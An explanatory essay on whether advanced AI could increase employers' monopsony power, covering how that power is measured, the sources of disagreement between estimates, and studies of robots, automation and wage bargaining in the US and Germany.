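# Will advanced AI increase employers' monopsony power over workers?

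## What employer power over wages is and how it is measured

Monopsony power is an employer's ability to pay workers less than they add to its revenue without losing most of them. The economist Joan Robinson introduced the word in 1933 at the suggestion of the classicist B. L. Hallward, who formed it from Greek words for a single buyer. Probably because of the name, most economists for decades associated monopsony with company towns, where one mine or mill did all the hiring, and so thought it rare. They now use the term far more widely. A supermarket in a large city competes for staff with hundreds of other employers, but it still has monopsony power, because most of its cashiers would still be working there a month after a 5% pay cut.

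Artificial intelligence could strengthen or weaken employers' power over wages. Wage data alone cannot show which, because pay can also fall for several reasons unrelated to that power.

### The wage rule

Economists measure employer power over wages by the firm's labour supply elasticity, η (eta), which is the percentage by which one firm's workforce changes when that firm alone changes its wage by 1%. If η is 2, a firm that cuts pay by 10% loses about 20% of its workers. In the textbook competitive market η is infinite, so a firm that cuts pay by one cent loses all its workers. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, a review of the field, define monopsony power as any finite η and regard it as meaningful when η is below about 10.

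To get from η to pay, let each worker add A dollars an hour to the firm's revenue. This is the marginal revenue product. Let the firm pay everyone the same wage w, and let L(w) be the number of people willing to work there at that wage. Hourly profit is

(A − w) × L(w)

A higher wage brings in more workers, each worth A − w to the firm, but the firm also has to pay it to everyone already there. Profit peaks where the gain and the cost are equal, which is where (A − w) × L′(w) = L(w). Dividing both sides by w × L′(w) leaves (A − w)/w on the left and exactly 1/η on the right. Rearranging gives the wage rule:

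w = η/(1+η) × A

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each add $30 an hour, and η is 2. The rule gives a wage of $20, so each worker gets 67% of what she adds and the firm keeps the rest. The firm has no reason to pay more. A 1% raise would cost it 20 cents an hour for each of the 100 workers, or $20, and the two workers it attracted would bring in $10 an hour each after wages, which is also $20. If η is 4, the wage is $24 and each worker gets 80%.

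The markdown is the share of a worker's marginal revenue product that the firm keeps, 1/(1+η). Other papers use the word for different quantities, so the same job can have very different markdowns. *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* (Azar and Marinescu, 2024) divides the gap between marginal revenue product and the wage by the wage. For the $20 worker who adds $30, that gives 50%, which is the raise she would get if the firm's power vanished. A markdown of m by this measure is m/(1+m) as a share of marginal revenue product. The paper puts the typical markdown in the literature at 15% to 50% of the wage, which is 13% to 33% of marginal revenue product. Some papers instead report the ratio of marginal product to wage (1.5 for her), and some report the inverse (0.67), which falls as employer power rises.

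### Where the power comes from

Naidu and Dube (2024), in *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets*, trace employers' power over wages to a small number of employers, the difficulty of finding other jobs, and differences between jobs that workers care about.

In the oldest model, a few firms compete by choosing how many people to hire, and workers see all jobs in the market as equivalent. Each firm's η then equals the elasticity of labour supply to the whole market divided by the firm's share of the jobs. Azar, Berry and Marinescu estimated the market-wide elasticity at about 0.5 for a single occupation in a single commuting area. At that value, an employer with a quarter of the jobs faces an η of 2, and one with a tenth faces an η of 5.

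Search frictions give even tiny firms power over wages. In a model by Burdett and Mortensen, all employers are equally productive, workers hear of job offers at random at rate λ, and they lose jobs at rate δ. The average wage is a weighted average of what a worker adds (A) and what she would live on without work (b), with weight λ/(δ+λ) on A. If A is $30, b is $12, and offers arrive five times as often as job losses, the average wage is $27. If offers become half as frequent, it drops to a little under $25, even though productivity is unchanged.

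A similar drop in offers may already have happened. Baksy, Caratelli and Engbom (2026) estimate in *The Long-Term Decline of the U.S. Job Ladder*, using survey data for 1982 to 2023, that an employed American's chance of being offered a better-paid job elsewhere has roughly halved since the 1980s. Nearly all of that period came before large language models, so weak job mobility in the 2020s is not by itself a sign that AI is the cause.

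The remaining source is that jobs paying the same wage differ in commute, hours, colleagues, and how the manager treats people, and workers weigh these things differently. Azar, Berry and Marinescu found that distance from home alone accounted for 18% of the variation in how much applicants on a large US job site valued a vacancy. Lamadon, Mogstad and Setzler estimated that the average American worker would give up 13% of earnings to stay in their current job. A firm can pay these workers less than another employer would and still keep them. Caldwell and colleagues think this is probably the largest of the three sources, although they say their relative importance in different settings remains an open question.

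*Labor Market Monopsony* (Kline, 2025), a review organised around the theory's weak points, derives the monopsony model from employers' ignorance of what each worker could get elsewhere. Because a firm cannot tell who would leave over a pay cut, it sets one wage, loses the people with better alternatives, and profits from the rest. If employers got much better at telling the two groups apart, much of the standard analysis would need redoing.

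### Measuring η from wages and quits

The most direct way to measure η is to vary pay at random and count how many workers join or stay. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi analysed a recruitment drive in which the Mexican government randomly assigned one of two salaries to each recruitment site. The higher salary, 33% above the lower, drew 26% more applications and raised the rate at which job offers turned into filled posts by 35%. Together these imply an η of about 2.15. Dube, Jacobs, Naidu and Suri ran a similar test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, by randomly varying pay between 5 and 15 cents per image. They found an η of only about 0.1. Taken literally, this means workers there are paid less than a tenth of the value they add, even though they can change employer in a few clicks. The estimate probably doesn't hold in the long run, since it comes from people deciding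 whether to do one more batch of images, but it is evidence against the idea that putting a labour market online makes it competitive.

*Outside Options and Labor Supply* (Caldwell and Oehlsen, 2026) uses random pay changes at Uber to measure how access to another employer affects Uber's power over wages. Access to a competing platform nearly doubled η, the elasticity of drivers' labor supply to Uber, and cut the implied markdown from 68% (an η of roughly 0.5) to about 50% (an η of roughly 1).

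Firms rarely let researchers randomise wages, so most of the evidence comes from events that raise one firm's wage for outside reasons. When Congress changed nurses' pay at Veterans Affairs hospitals but not at neighbouring hospitals, Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs found that nurse employment barely responded (η of about 0.1). Emanuel and Harrington studied a warehouse company that adopted a $15 minimum wage after the pandemic. Their figures imply an η of about 17, which would make the market close to competitive. Both studies are careful, and their estimates differ too much to justify applying a single η to all workers.

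Many datasets record who leaves a firm but not who considered joining it. Economists therefore often estimate how strongly the leaving rate responds to the wage, called the separation elasticity, and double it to estimate how strongly the firm's size responds. The reason for doubling is easiest to see in the Burdett–Mortensen model. A firm of steady size hires as many people as it loses, so its size N equals recruits R divided by the leaving rate s. Better offers elsewhere make people leave a low-paying firm and also make it hard for that firm to recruit, so in this model R is proportional to 1/s. N is therefore proportional to 1/s², and a raise that cuts the leaving rate by 1% increases the firm's size by about 2%.

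Bassier, Dube and Naidu applied this to payroll records from Oregon for 2000 to 2017. They compared workers who had left the same employer for new firms with different pay policies, then tracked who quit the new job. Where pay was 10% higher, quits were 20% to 30% lower. Their preferred estimate of the separation elasticity was 2.1, so η is 4.2 and the markdown is 19%.

The shortcut of doubling the leaving-rate elasticity holds only when the elasticities are constant and the firm is neither growing nor shrinking. Datta's study of London measured the leaving and recruitment elasticities separately at a large employer covered by local living-wage rules. The leaving elasticity was 1.6 and the recruitment elasticity was about 3, so adding them gives about 4.6, where doubling the first would have given 3.2. Caldwell and colleagues doubt that simple addition is right in that case either. An office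 that is cutting its staff by a third because of new software is not in a steady state, and the quits of people who expect to lose their jobs anyway are a poor guide to η.

η also changes with conditions in the labour market as a whole. Autor, Dube and McGrew found that quits became much more sensitive to pay in the tight American labour market after the pandemic, especially among workers without degrees. AI tools arrived during this change, so any comparison of η before and after their arrival has to allow for it.

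Another approach uses shocks to demand for a firm's product. Kroft and colleagues compared American construction firms that won government contracts at auction with firms that had not. A winner needs more workers and has to raise pay to hire them. Dividing the percentage rise in employment by the percentage rise in wages gives η, which they estimated at about 4. But a firm trying to grow quickly may also advertise more or improve conditions. Some of the rise in employment is then not due to the wage, and the estimate of η is too high.

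### Measuring the markdown or the number of employers

Some researchers estimate the marginal revenue product directly instead of using η. They fit a production function, an equation relating a firm's output to its inputs, and compare how much each input contributes with how much the firm spends on it. Suppose 1% more materials raises output by 0.6%, and materials cost the firm 50% of revenue. The ratio is 1.2, which measures the firm's power over its customers if it buys materials in a competitive market. If 1% more labour raises output by 0.36% and wages are 20% of revenue, the ratio for labour is 1.8. Dividing 1.8 by 1.2 gives 1.5, so workers add 1.5 times what they earn and the markdown is 33%.

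Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein estimated markdowns for American manufacturing plants from 1976 to 2014 and found that the average plant's workers added 53% more than they earned, which is a markdown of 35% and an η of 1.88. Mertens found that the markdown in German manufacturing widened from 24% in 1995 to 30% in 2014.

This method can be unreliable for studying AI. Caldwell and colleagues point out that technology which raises the productivity of some inputs more than others can bias the estimate of what labour adds, and software that takes over part of a team's work is technology of this kind. If labour's contribution to output falls and the fitted equation misses the change, the shrinking wage bill will look like a widening markdown, even though the firm has no more power over its workers than before. A rise in the markdown estimated this way during fast automation is therefore weak evidence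 of growing employer power unless the researcher has dealt with this problem.

Employer concentration is easier to compute. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each employer's share of local jobs or vacancies. Ten equal employers give 0.1 and a single employer gives 1. *Employer Concentration and Outside Options* (Schubert, Stansbury and Taska, 2022) computes the index from online job advertisements for more than 100,000 combinations of occupation and metropolitan area in the United States between 2011 and 2019. Places with few employers may pay low wages because they are unproductive, so the paper uses only the changes in concentration that came from large firms' national hiring drives. When a national chain hires everywhere, concentration rises in towns where it was already a dominant employer and falls in towns where it was small, and these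 changes have little to do with the local economy.

Moving from the median to the 95th percentile of employer concentration lowered wages by 2.6% on average. The effect was 7.3% for the quarter of occupations whose workers least often move to other occupations, such as registered nurses and security guards, and close to zero for the most mobile quarter, which includes bank tellers. In a revised draft under the same title, Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2024) report larger effects of about 6% on average, 10% for the least mobile quarter, and 3% for the most mobile. When they widened each labour market to include the occupations that workers move into, the average effect rose to about 13%. They estimate that almost one in six of the 117 million workers in their data lose 2% or more of their pay to concentration. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, since the average more than doubled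 between drafts. Both drafts find a gap between mobile and immobile workers, which is more useful here because AI may well change how easily people move between occupations.

Concentration is still a rough proxy for monopsony power. It misses the power that comes from search frictions and from differences between jobs, and it can rise for a benign reason, when a more productive firm expands and pays more. Local concentration was also falling before AI. Berger, Herkenhoff and Mongey (2022) found in *Labor Market Power* that average concentration in American local labour markets, weighted by payroll, fell from 0.16 in 1977 to 0.11 in 2013.

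### Why the numbers disagree

Caldwell and colleagues collected 73 studies of η. The median estimate is 1.9, the mean is 3.0, and the middle half lie between 1.2 and 3.7. At the median, a firm that followed the wage rule would keep about 34% of what its workers add. Caldwell and colleagues break down 69 of the studies by method as follows.

| Method | Studies | Median η | Mean η | Worker's share under the wage rule, at the median |
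|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments that randomise pay | 7 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 68% |
| Outside events that change a firm's wage | 16 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 59% |
| Outside events that change demand for a firm's product | 9 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 79% |
| Production functions | 6 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 69% |
| Statistical comparisons without an experiment or outside event | 26 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 60% |
| Calibrated models | 5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 63% |

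The spread partly reflects real differences between the markets for nurses, warehouse staff and drivers. It also reflects how long the studies last, since workers need months or years to find another job and most experiments last weeks. In a single study, Bassier and Manning found an η of 1 to 2 in the short run and 4 to 6 in the long run.

Rivals' reactions also affect estimates of η. If a firm raises its wage and its neighbours match it, few workers move, and η looks lower than it is. Berger and colleagues built a model that allows for such reactions and fitted it to firms' responses to state tax changes. Small firms had a measured elasticity of about 2, but the elasticity consistent with the model was about 10. By this estimate, small firms have little monopsony power and large ones have most of it. But this result depends heavily on the model, and the direct evidence that firms react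 to one another's wages is mixed. For example, Derenoncourt and Weil found that when large low-wage employers adopted company-wide minimum wages, other firms nearby did not change theirs.

Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results and leave out dull ones, also affects the estimates. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), a synthesis of earlier meta-analyses, corrects for this bias and finds wages about 12% below marginal product, compared with 34% at the uncorrected median. The corrected gap corresponds to an η of around 7.

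So plausible figures for the typical markdown range from roughly 12% to 35%. The long-run estimates are probably the better guide to a lasting change such as AI, and they point to the lower half of that range. Even at 12%, employers have considerable power to set pay. Because the range is so wide, a study can show that AI has changed η only if it compares the same workers over time using the same method. A new estimate of 1.5 would not show that η had fallen from an older estimate of 3 if the two came from different methods, since the methods alone could explain the gap.

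### Having the power and using it

A firm may not use all of its monopsony power, so the elasticity alone doesn't determine its markdown. If the legal minimum wage equals the value workers add, the firm's markdown is zero. It still faces a low η, since a pay cut would not drive everyone away. Pay norms can also limit how much of its power a firm uses. Many companies pay the same wage for a job in every city, whatever the local competition, and workers resent earning less than their colleagues.

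Firms may also pay above the rule because higher pay makes people work harder, or because workers bargain, individually or through a union.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that firms do not use all their power over wages. First, an η of 3, the mean across studies, combined with standard estimates of how much labour contributes to output, implies that wages should make up between 47% and 60% of national income. Caldwell and colleagues note that the lower end is well below the share workers actually get. Second, Kline points out that many published elasticities, taken at face value, imply profit margins that real companies do not earn. He suggests this is because η varies with the wage and because changing the size of a workforce is costly. If he is right, some of the mismatch comes from the estimates and not from employers' restraint.

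The other is a study by Acemoglu, He and Le Maire of companies in the United States and Denmark that put managers with business degrees in charge. Wages fell, more workers quit, profits rose, and productivity did not change. Caldwell and colleagues take this to mean that the companies already had power over wages, and that managers who had come up from the shop floor had chosen not to use it. If a change of manager can lead a company to use that power, software that recommends pay might too, even if workers could leave as easily as before.

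The wage rule also assumes that a firm pays everyone the same wage. A firm that knew the lowest wage each worker would accept could pay exactly that. Most of its current staff would then earn less than under the rule, though the firm would also hire some people it now turns away because they want more than the going wage. Its η would not change. A rise in η does not always protect workers from such an employer, which can match the good offers a few workers get and leave everyone else's pay unchanged.

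### Four reasons pay can fall

Suppose a company adopts an AI system and the average wage of a group of its workers drops from $20 an hour to $18. This could have happened in four ways, and the payroll totals would look the same in each.

Pay may fall because the work is worth less. Suppose the amount each worker adds falls from $30 an hour to $27, because the system does part of the job or customers pay less for it. With η at 2, pay under the wage rule falls from $20 to $18, and the employer still keeps a third of what the worker adds. Researchers can detect this drop in value with data on output or revenue per worker if they can separate the worker's contribution from the machine's.

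Or η may have fallen. If workers still add $30 but have fewer other places to work, so that η drops from 2 to 1.5, the rule again gives $18. The firm's share rises from 33% to 40%. The fall in η would show up as quits and job applications responding less to pay than they used to.

Worker rents, meaning pay above the least that workers would accept to stay, may have shrunk. Suppose η was 1.5 all along and the rule gave $18, but the firm paid $20 because a union had won that wage or because the firm needed the extra $2 to keep people working hard. If the AI system weakens the union or makes effort easy to check, workers can lose the $2. Workers can also lose rents if their employer learns to set pay person by person. In these cases the firm uses more of the power it already had. Quits should rise as pay falls, but their sensitivity to pay should stay about the same.

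The average may instead have fallen because the mix of workers changed. If experienced people on $25 leave and beginners on $15 replace them, the average falls even though nobody's pay was cut. Following the same individuals over time, instead of comparing averages, removes most of this problem.

Strictly speaking, monopsony power rises only when η falls. Losing a rent hurts the worker just as much, and many people would call that employer power too, but the remedies differ. Making it easier to change jobs raises η, but it does much less for someone whose work has lost its value, because every other employer will also pay less for it.

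The four can happen together and mask one another's effects. If an AI tool raises what a worker adds from $30 to $36 and lowers η from 2 to 1.25, her wage stays at $20, but the firm's share of what she adds rises from 33% to 44%. A study of wages alone would find no effect. For the same reason, a rise in pay after AI arrives does not show that employers have lost power.

AI could act through any of these. Closer monitoring may remove the premium firms pay to secure effort. Breaking work into standard tasks may make each worker easier to replace, though it may also make their skills easier to sell to other employers. The threat of replacement by AI can weaken workers in pay negotiations even before firms adopt it. Pay-setting algorithms may let firms estimate which workers would leave over a pay cut. AI assistants may let people do jobs they could not do before, which would raise η by giving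 them more jobs to choose from.

Better search tools may bring workers more offers and help rival firms poach them, although Caldwell and colleagues note that economists once wrongly expected the internet to end search frictions. If AI reduces hiring across an occupation, the remaining workers have fewer outside offers. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) finds that job-switching in the United States has fallen more among workers highly exposed to AI since large language models arrived, but weaker demand for their work could explain this as easily as a lower η. Machines that replace workers may also cut pay more in places with few employers, where displaced workers have almost nowhere else to use their skills.

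## Industrial robots in US regions with few employers

Industrial robots, the machines that weld, paint and move parts in factories, spread through American manufacturing from the 1980s onwards. Some went into places where dozens of firms competed for workers, and others into places where a few plants offered most of the jobs. Economists have used this difference to study whether employers who already have power over wages automate more, and whether automation harms their workers more. The evidence suggests that it does harm them more. Theorists disagree about whether these employers automate more, and there is little data on the question.

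### Why replacing one worker can lower everyone else's pay

Under the wage rule, one more worker costs a firm w(1+1/η), which is her wage plus the raises everyone else gets. A firm that can hire as many workers as it wants at the going wage pays only w for each additional worker. Azar, Chugunova and colleagues (2023) point out in *Monopsony and Automation* that, conversely, a firm that needs one fewer worker can pay the rest less.

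Suppose the firm with 100 workers at $20 an hour and an η of 2 could fill one of its 100 jobs with a machine that costs $25 an hour. It would then need 1% fewer workers, so it could cut the wage by 0.5%, or 10 cents, and still have enough staff. It would save $20 an hour on the worker it replaces and about $10 on the other 99, or about $30 in total, so the machine would be worth using. A firm that took the $20 wage as given would save only $20 and would not use the machine.

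The purchase benefits the firm but wastes resources overall. The machine uses $25 of resources to do a job that the worker who left was willing to do for about $20. The firm comes out ahead only because it pays the remaining staff $10 less in total.

The firm keeps replacing workers with machines until hiring one more worker would cost it $25, counting the raise it would have to give the others. This happens at a wage of about $16.70, with 69 workers and 31 machines. The firm loses about $155 an hour on the machines, since each costs $5 more than the worker it replaced did, and gains about $230 an hour from paying the other 69 people less. Its η is still 2, and it still keeps a third of what the marginal worker is worth to it, because she is now worth only the $25 that a machine would cost in her place. The firm would not have bought the machines without its power over wages, but a researcher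 who measured the markdown before and after would find no change and might conclude that this power had nothing to do with the pay cut.

The full model has many tasks, ranked by how much better people are at them than machines. Each firm would automate up to the task where the cost of labour relative to machines equals the productivity of labour relative to machines, and employer power pushes that point further up the ranking. But firms cannot automate tasks for which no machine exists yet, so the effect of a technical advance depends on whether firms already wanted to automate the task. If no firm did, nothing happens. If the new machine is so cheap that every firm buys it, the damage to jobs can be greater in competitive labour markets. If the price is in between, as with the $25 machine, only powerful employers automate.

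Azar and colleagues simulated the model 10,000 times for each level of employer power. Automation eliminated fewer jobs where employers were more powerful when they let the technical limit vary only slightly between economies, but more jobs when they let it vary widely. Their theory therefore doesn't establish whether employer power increases or reduces job losses from automation.

### The evidence from 722 commuting zones

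The data cover 722 commuting zones, clusters of counties within which most people live and work, in the continental United States from 1990 to 2015. There are no figures for the number of robots in each zone, so exposure is estimated with a method from an earlier study of robots and jobs by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. For each of 19 industries, the method takes the growth in robots per worker in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which adopted robots earlier than the United States, and subtracts the part due to growth in output. It then weights the industries by their share of each zone's jobs in 1970. A zone that made a lot of cars in 1970 therefore gets a high score, even if its own factories later bought few robots. European figures are useful because conditions in American towns are very unlikely to have caused them.

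Azar and colleagues measured employer power by the HHI of employment in each local industry, averaged across the industries in a zone. They used the 1990 HHI so that robots installed later could not have affected it.

Across all zones, one more robot per thousand workers lowered employment by about 2% and hourly wages by about 2.5%. The effects were larger in zones with fewer employers. The table shows the effects implied by the published coefficients for zones at the 25th and 75th percentiles of employer concentration.

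| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | All zones, weighted by population | 25th percentile of concentration (HHI 0.22) | 75th percentile (HHI 0.44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | −2.3% | −4.1% | −6.9% |
| Manufacturing employment | −2.8% | −6.9% | −13.3% |
| Hourly wages (to 2007 only) | −2.6% | −3.3% | −4.4% |
| Share of working-age people outside the labour force | +0.8 points | +1.9 points | +3.7 points |

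Azar and colleagues describe the employment effect as about 60% stronger at the 75th percentile of employer concentration, although their coefficients give closer to 70%. The wage effect is about 35% stronger. Unemployment rose about as much in concentrated zones as in less concentrated ones, so the extra people who lost work in concentrated zones mostly stopped looking for it, as one would expect if they had few other employers to apply to.

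The average effect is smaller than the effect at either percentile because the regressions weight zones by population, and most Americans live in large cities where concentration is far lower than 0.22. The coefficients imply a typical concentration of around 0.08. The headline comparison is therefore between two kinds of fairly small labour market, and applies less to Chicago than to towns several hours away. As a check, Azar and colleagues divided the zones into four groups with equal populations, and the losses were still generally larger in the more concentrated groups.

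The wage result is the less certain of the two. It covers only the years up to 2007, and the estimate of how much concentration adds is only a little over twice its standard error, so the true gap could be much smaller than 35%. The regressions also let the effect of robots vary only with concentration. Zones with few employers tend to be small and remote, and either of those could make a factory's layoffs harder to absorb. The regressions control for population, which allows small places to grow at a different rate but doesn't allow robots to affect them differently.

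The lack of local data on robots is a bigger gap, because it leaves unclear why the losses were larger. Powerful employers may have bought more robots, as in the $25 example. Or they may have bought the same number as everyone else, and the people they replaced had nowhere else to work. The second explanation doesn't require any link between employer power and the decision to automate. Azar and colleagues correctly say that the pattern is consistent with the first explanation, but it is just as consistent with the second.

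Their model also implies that a legal minimum wage could reduce automation by powerful employers, because a firm that cannot cut its remaining workers' pay saves only $20 by replacing a worker. However, *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), which uses US Census records, reports that a 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by roughly 8%.

### Cheap labour as a reason not to automate

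Balmaceda (2025), in *Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and Labor Market Power*, predicts the opposite, that firms automate less as their power over workers grows. In his model, a firm first compares the profit it would make from a worker with the profit from a machine, and decides whether to automate the job entirely. It sets a wage only if it decides to hire.

In the same example, the worker's low pay protects her job from automation. She adds $30 an hour and earns $20, which leaves the firm $10. A machine that does the same job for $25 an hour would leave it $5, so the firm keeps her. If more employers compete for her and η rises from 2 to 9, the wage rule gives $27, the firm's profit on her falls to $3, and it buys the machine.

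The two models give different results for the same machine, mainly because they differ in how much of the workforce a firm replaces at once. Filling all 100 posts with machines would cost the firm $2,500 an hour, more than its $2,000 wage bill, so it would never do that. Replacing 31 workers cuts the cost of filling the posts to about $1,920, because the firm can then pay the other 69 less. In Balmaceda's model, a firm that automates a job replaces everyone in it, so it cannot make this saving. Which model suits a factory depends on its pay scales. If robots take over half the welding and the remaining welders are on the same scale as those who left, the incentive described by Azar and colleagues applies. If robots take over all the welding and the assemblers have a separate scale, Balmaceda's comparison is more accurate.

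The models also differ in what happens when employers have no power. A firm without power would refuse the $25 machine if it could hire at $20. But if every employer in town lost its power, wages would rise towards $30, and they would all want the machine. The prediction in *Monopsony and Automation* still holds because powerful employers as a group hire fewer people, and when labour is scarcer in production, each worker adds more relative to a machine. This requires some people to give up paid work when wages are low. If everyone kept working whatever the pay, employer power would lower wages in that model without changing how much firms automate.

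They do agree that firms with power over wages can automate jobs that people would do better. In Balmaceda's model, the firm keeps everything a machine earns but has to share what a worker earns. It therefore prefers a machine that clears $12 an hour to a worker who adds $30, of which the firm keeps only $10. The model also includes generative AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Firms use it efficiently in the jobs they keep, because the wage is already set and any extra output is theirs. But they keep too few jobs, so they use too little of it overall.

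Balmaceda offers two correlations in support. The first, across the same 722 commuting zones, is between employer concentration and the presence in 2015 of a robot integrator, a company that installs and programs robots. Zones where concentration was one standard deviation higher were 5 to 7.5 percentage points less likely to have an integrator, depending on how he treated job advertisements that did not name the employer. This is weak evidence of what local firms did, because factories can bring in an integrator from a neighboring zone and because his concentration data run from 2007 to 2021, so some of them come after the outcome they are meant to explain. The estimate also shrank by about two thirds when he added controls for population, education and industry.

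His other correlation covers about 100 countries. He measures the markdown as marginal product divided by the wage. It averages 1.60, which means that firms keep about 37% of what workers add. He estimates that countries where the ratio was one standard deviation higher imported about 44% fewer robots per industrial worker between 1996 and 2015. But rich countries have more robots and narrower markdowns. When he controlled for income per person, population, schooling and age, the coefficient fell by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Among high-income countries, there was almost no relationship. His markdown estimates also assume that all firms in an industry share one production function across countries, which is hard to believe of a garment factory in Bangladesh and one in Italy.

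Evidence on what individual employers bought is rare, and the best of it comes from Illinois coal mines between 1884 and 1902, when owners were deciding whether to buy mechanical coal cutters. Rubens (2022) studied these mines in *Labor-Market Power, Deadweight Loss, and Technology Adoption*, defining employer power as the owner's strength in wage talks with the miners' union. An owner had to pay for the cutters before the talks, and a strong union could then claim part of the gain, which made the investment less attractive. After strikes in 1898 strengthened the union, the mines where miners had struck adopted fewer machines. Rubens estimates that a 5% increase in employers' bargaining power would have raised the use of cutters by 45% and reduced workers' surplus (their gain from having the jobs) by 22%.

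This seems to support the view that employers' power encourages automation, but an earlier version of the same paper, *Oligopsony Power and Factor-Biased Technology Adoption*, reported that employers' power over skilled miners had reduced the use of cutting machines in the same industry. Even with mine-level records of machines, wages and output, the sign of the effect depended on whether power was modeled as an ability to underpay skilled miners or as an ability to keep the gains from investment. Studies with much cruder data cannot be expected to identify the sign more reliably.

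### Machines aimed at well-paid jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026) studies jobs that pay rents, meaning wages above what the same person could earn elsewhere. Firms have the most to gain from automating these jobs. Suppose a plant pays $27 an hour to workers who would earn $20 in other local jobs, and a machine can do the same work for $24 an hour. The firm saves $3 an hour by buying the machine. The workers move to jobs where their work is worth $20 an hour, so the economy spends $24 to free up $20 of labour.

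The waste has the same cause as with the $25 machine. In both cases, a worker costs the firm more than she gives up by working there, and the firm bases its decision on its own cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo say in a footnote that employers' power over wages acts like a tax on hiring and has similar effects. Their result also fits Balmaceda's argument better than one might expect, because jobs that pay workers well tend to leave the firm less profit, and those are the jobs that firms automate in his argument.

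To measure this, they divided Americans into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and birthplace, and estimated what share of each group's tasks firms automated between 1980 and 2016. They based the estimates on the decline in labour's share of income attributable to robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery in 49 industries, and on which groups did routine work in those industries. A group that lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks had wage growth about 19% lower than other groups.

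They then split the 19% wage loss into two parts. Workers near the bottom of each group's pay range probably had no rents to lose, so the fall of about 15% at the 30th percentile should reflect lower demand for the group's work. Wages fell further higher up, especially between the 70th and 95th percentiles, which added the remaining 4%. About one fifth of the loss therefore came from losing unusually well-paid jobs. Dividing this extra loss by the share of tasks automated implies that the automated jobs had paid about 37% more than the workers' alternatives.

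As a check, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared where people worked before and after. Exposed groups moved out of jobs that people rarely quit and jobs whose former holders took large pay cuts after a layoff. Estimates of the lost rent from four such measures range from 19% to 45%, with a central estimate of 35%. The quit measure is ambiguous here because people rarely leave a job that pays well, but they also rarely leave when the town has no other employer. High pay is probably the main reason, since the low-quit jobs in their data mostly paid well compared with other jobs held by people of the same background.

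Scaled up to the whole economy, their estimates imply that automation accounts for 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups since 1980, including 10 percentage points from lost rents. They also estimate that automation's cost savings would have raised productivity by 3% over the period, but that moving workers out of high-rent jobs cancelled 60% to 90% of the gain. I think the productivity figure is the least secure because it assumes that every kind of automation cut costs by 30%, an estimate that comes from industrial robots. If software saved more than that, the cancelled share would be smaller.

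The workers in this study lost pay because they lost access to good jobs, which could have happened without any change in η. If a welder moves from a job paying $27 an hour to one paying $20, her new employer may have no more power over her than her old one did.

### Few employers and weak competition are different things

All of this research takes employers' existing power as given and studies the effects of automation. Fixing concentration at its 1990 level keeps robots from influencing the measure, but it also means the regressions cannot show whether robots later made employers more powerful. Azar and colleagues cite Firooz, Liu and Wang, who found that automation increased the concentration of sales in American industries but had no notable effect on the concentration of employment. Studies that estimate the markdown directly, as researchers have done for German factories, come closer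 to showing whether automation increases employers' power.

Concentration is also a rough stand-in for η because it leaves out search frictions and differences between jobs. The index in the robot study counts each workplace as a separate employer, so a company with three plants in one zone looks like three competitors, and employers look weaker than they are. It also treats each industry as a separate labour market, as if a forklift driver at a furniture factory could not get a job at the food plant next door, which makes employers look stronger than they are. Nobody measured how quits or applications responded to pay in the 722 zones, so the results cannot show how much more harm a robot does when η is 2 instead of 4.

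## The threat of robots in German factories

Robots may increase employers' power over wages even at German factories that have not bought any. In theory, an employer who could use a machine has less to lose if wage talks fail, so the worker has to accept lower pay. The German evidence for this is thin, and nearly all of it comes from one small group of workers.

### How a machine nobody has bought can lower pay

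Suppose a worker produces $30 an hour for a firm and could earn $18 elsewhere. If they can't agree on pay, she takes the other job and the firm earns nothing from the empty post. Agreeing is therefore worth $12 an hour to the two of them together. If they bargain equally well, they split that evenly, so she gets $24 and the firm keeps $6.

Now suppose a machine comes on the market that does the same work for $27 an hour. If talks fail, the firm can buy it and make $3 an hour, so an agreement is worth only $9 more than no agreement. The worker gets $18 plus half of that $9, or $22.50. The firm doesn't buy the machine, because she is cheaper, but the option to buy it lowers her wage by $1.50 an hour and widens the markdown from 20% to 25%, although she adds as much value as before.

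In general, her wage is

v + s × (m − v)

where v is what she could earn elsewhere, s is her share of the gain from agreeing, and m is what she adds or what the machine costs, whichever is lower. A machine at $31 changes nothing, because the firm would lose money on it. A machine at $20 pulls her wage down to $19, and one at less than $18 replaces her. Anywhere between $18 and $30, the machine lowers her pay without the firm installing it.

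The threat works only if the two sides negotiate and the worker has something to lose. A firm that posts a wage, as in the wage rule, either buys a machine or ignores it. In a negotiation, the $27 machine lowers the worker's wage by $2.25 an hour if s is three quarters and by 75 cents if s is one quarter. The lost pay is a rent. Her other job still pays $18, so η need not have changed.

*Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2024) builds this mechanism into a model of the business cycle. Firms post vacancies, unemployed people search for them, and a firm that fails to fill a vacancy can automate the position. That option makes an open vacancy more valuable, so the firm loses less if wage talks with a job seeker fail. In a boom, workers would normally win large raises because other jobs are easy to find. In the model, the threat of automation also grows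 in booms and offsets part of this advantage, so wages rise less. Each hire is then more profitable, and firms post more vacancies. The threat holds down pay while increasing hiring, whereas a firm in the textbook monopsony model underpays by employing fewer people.

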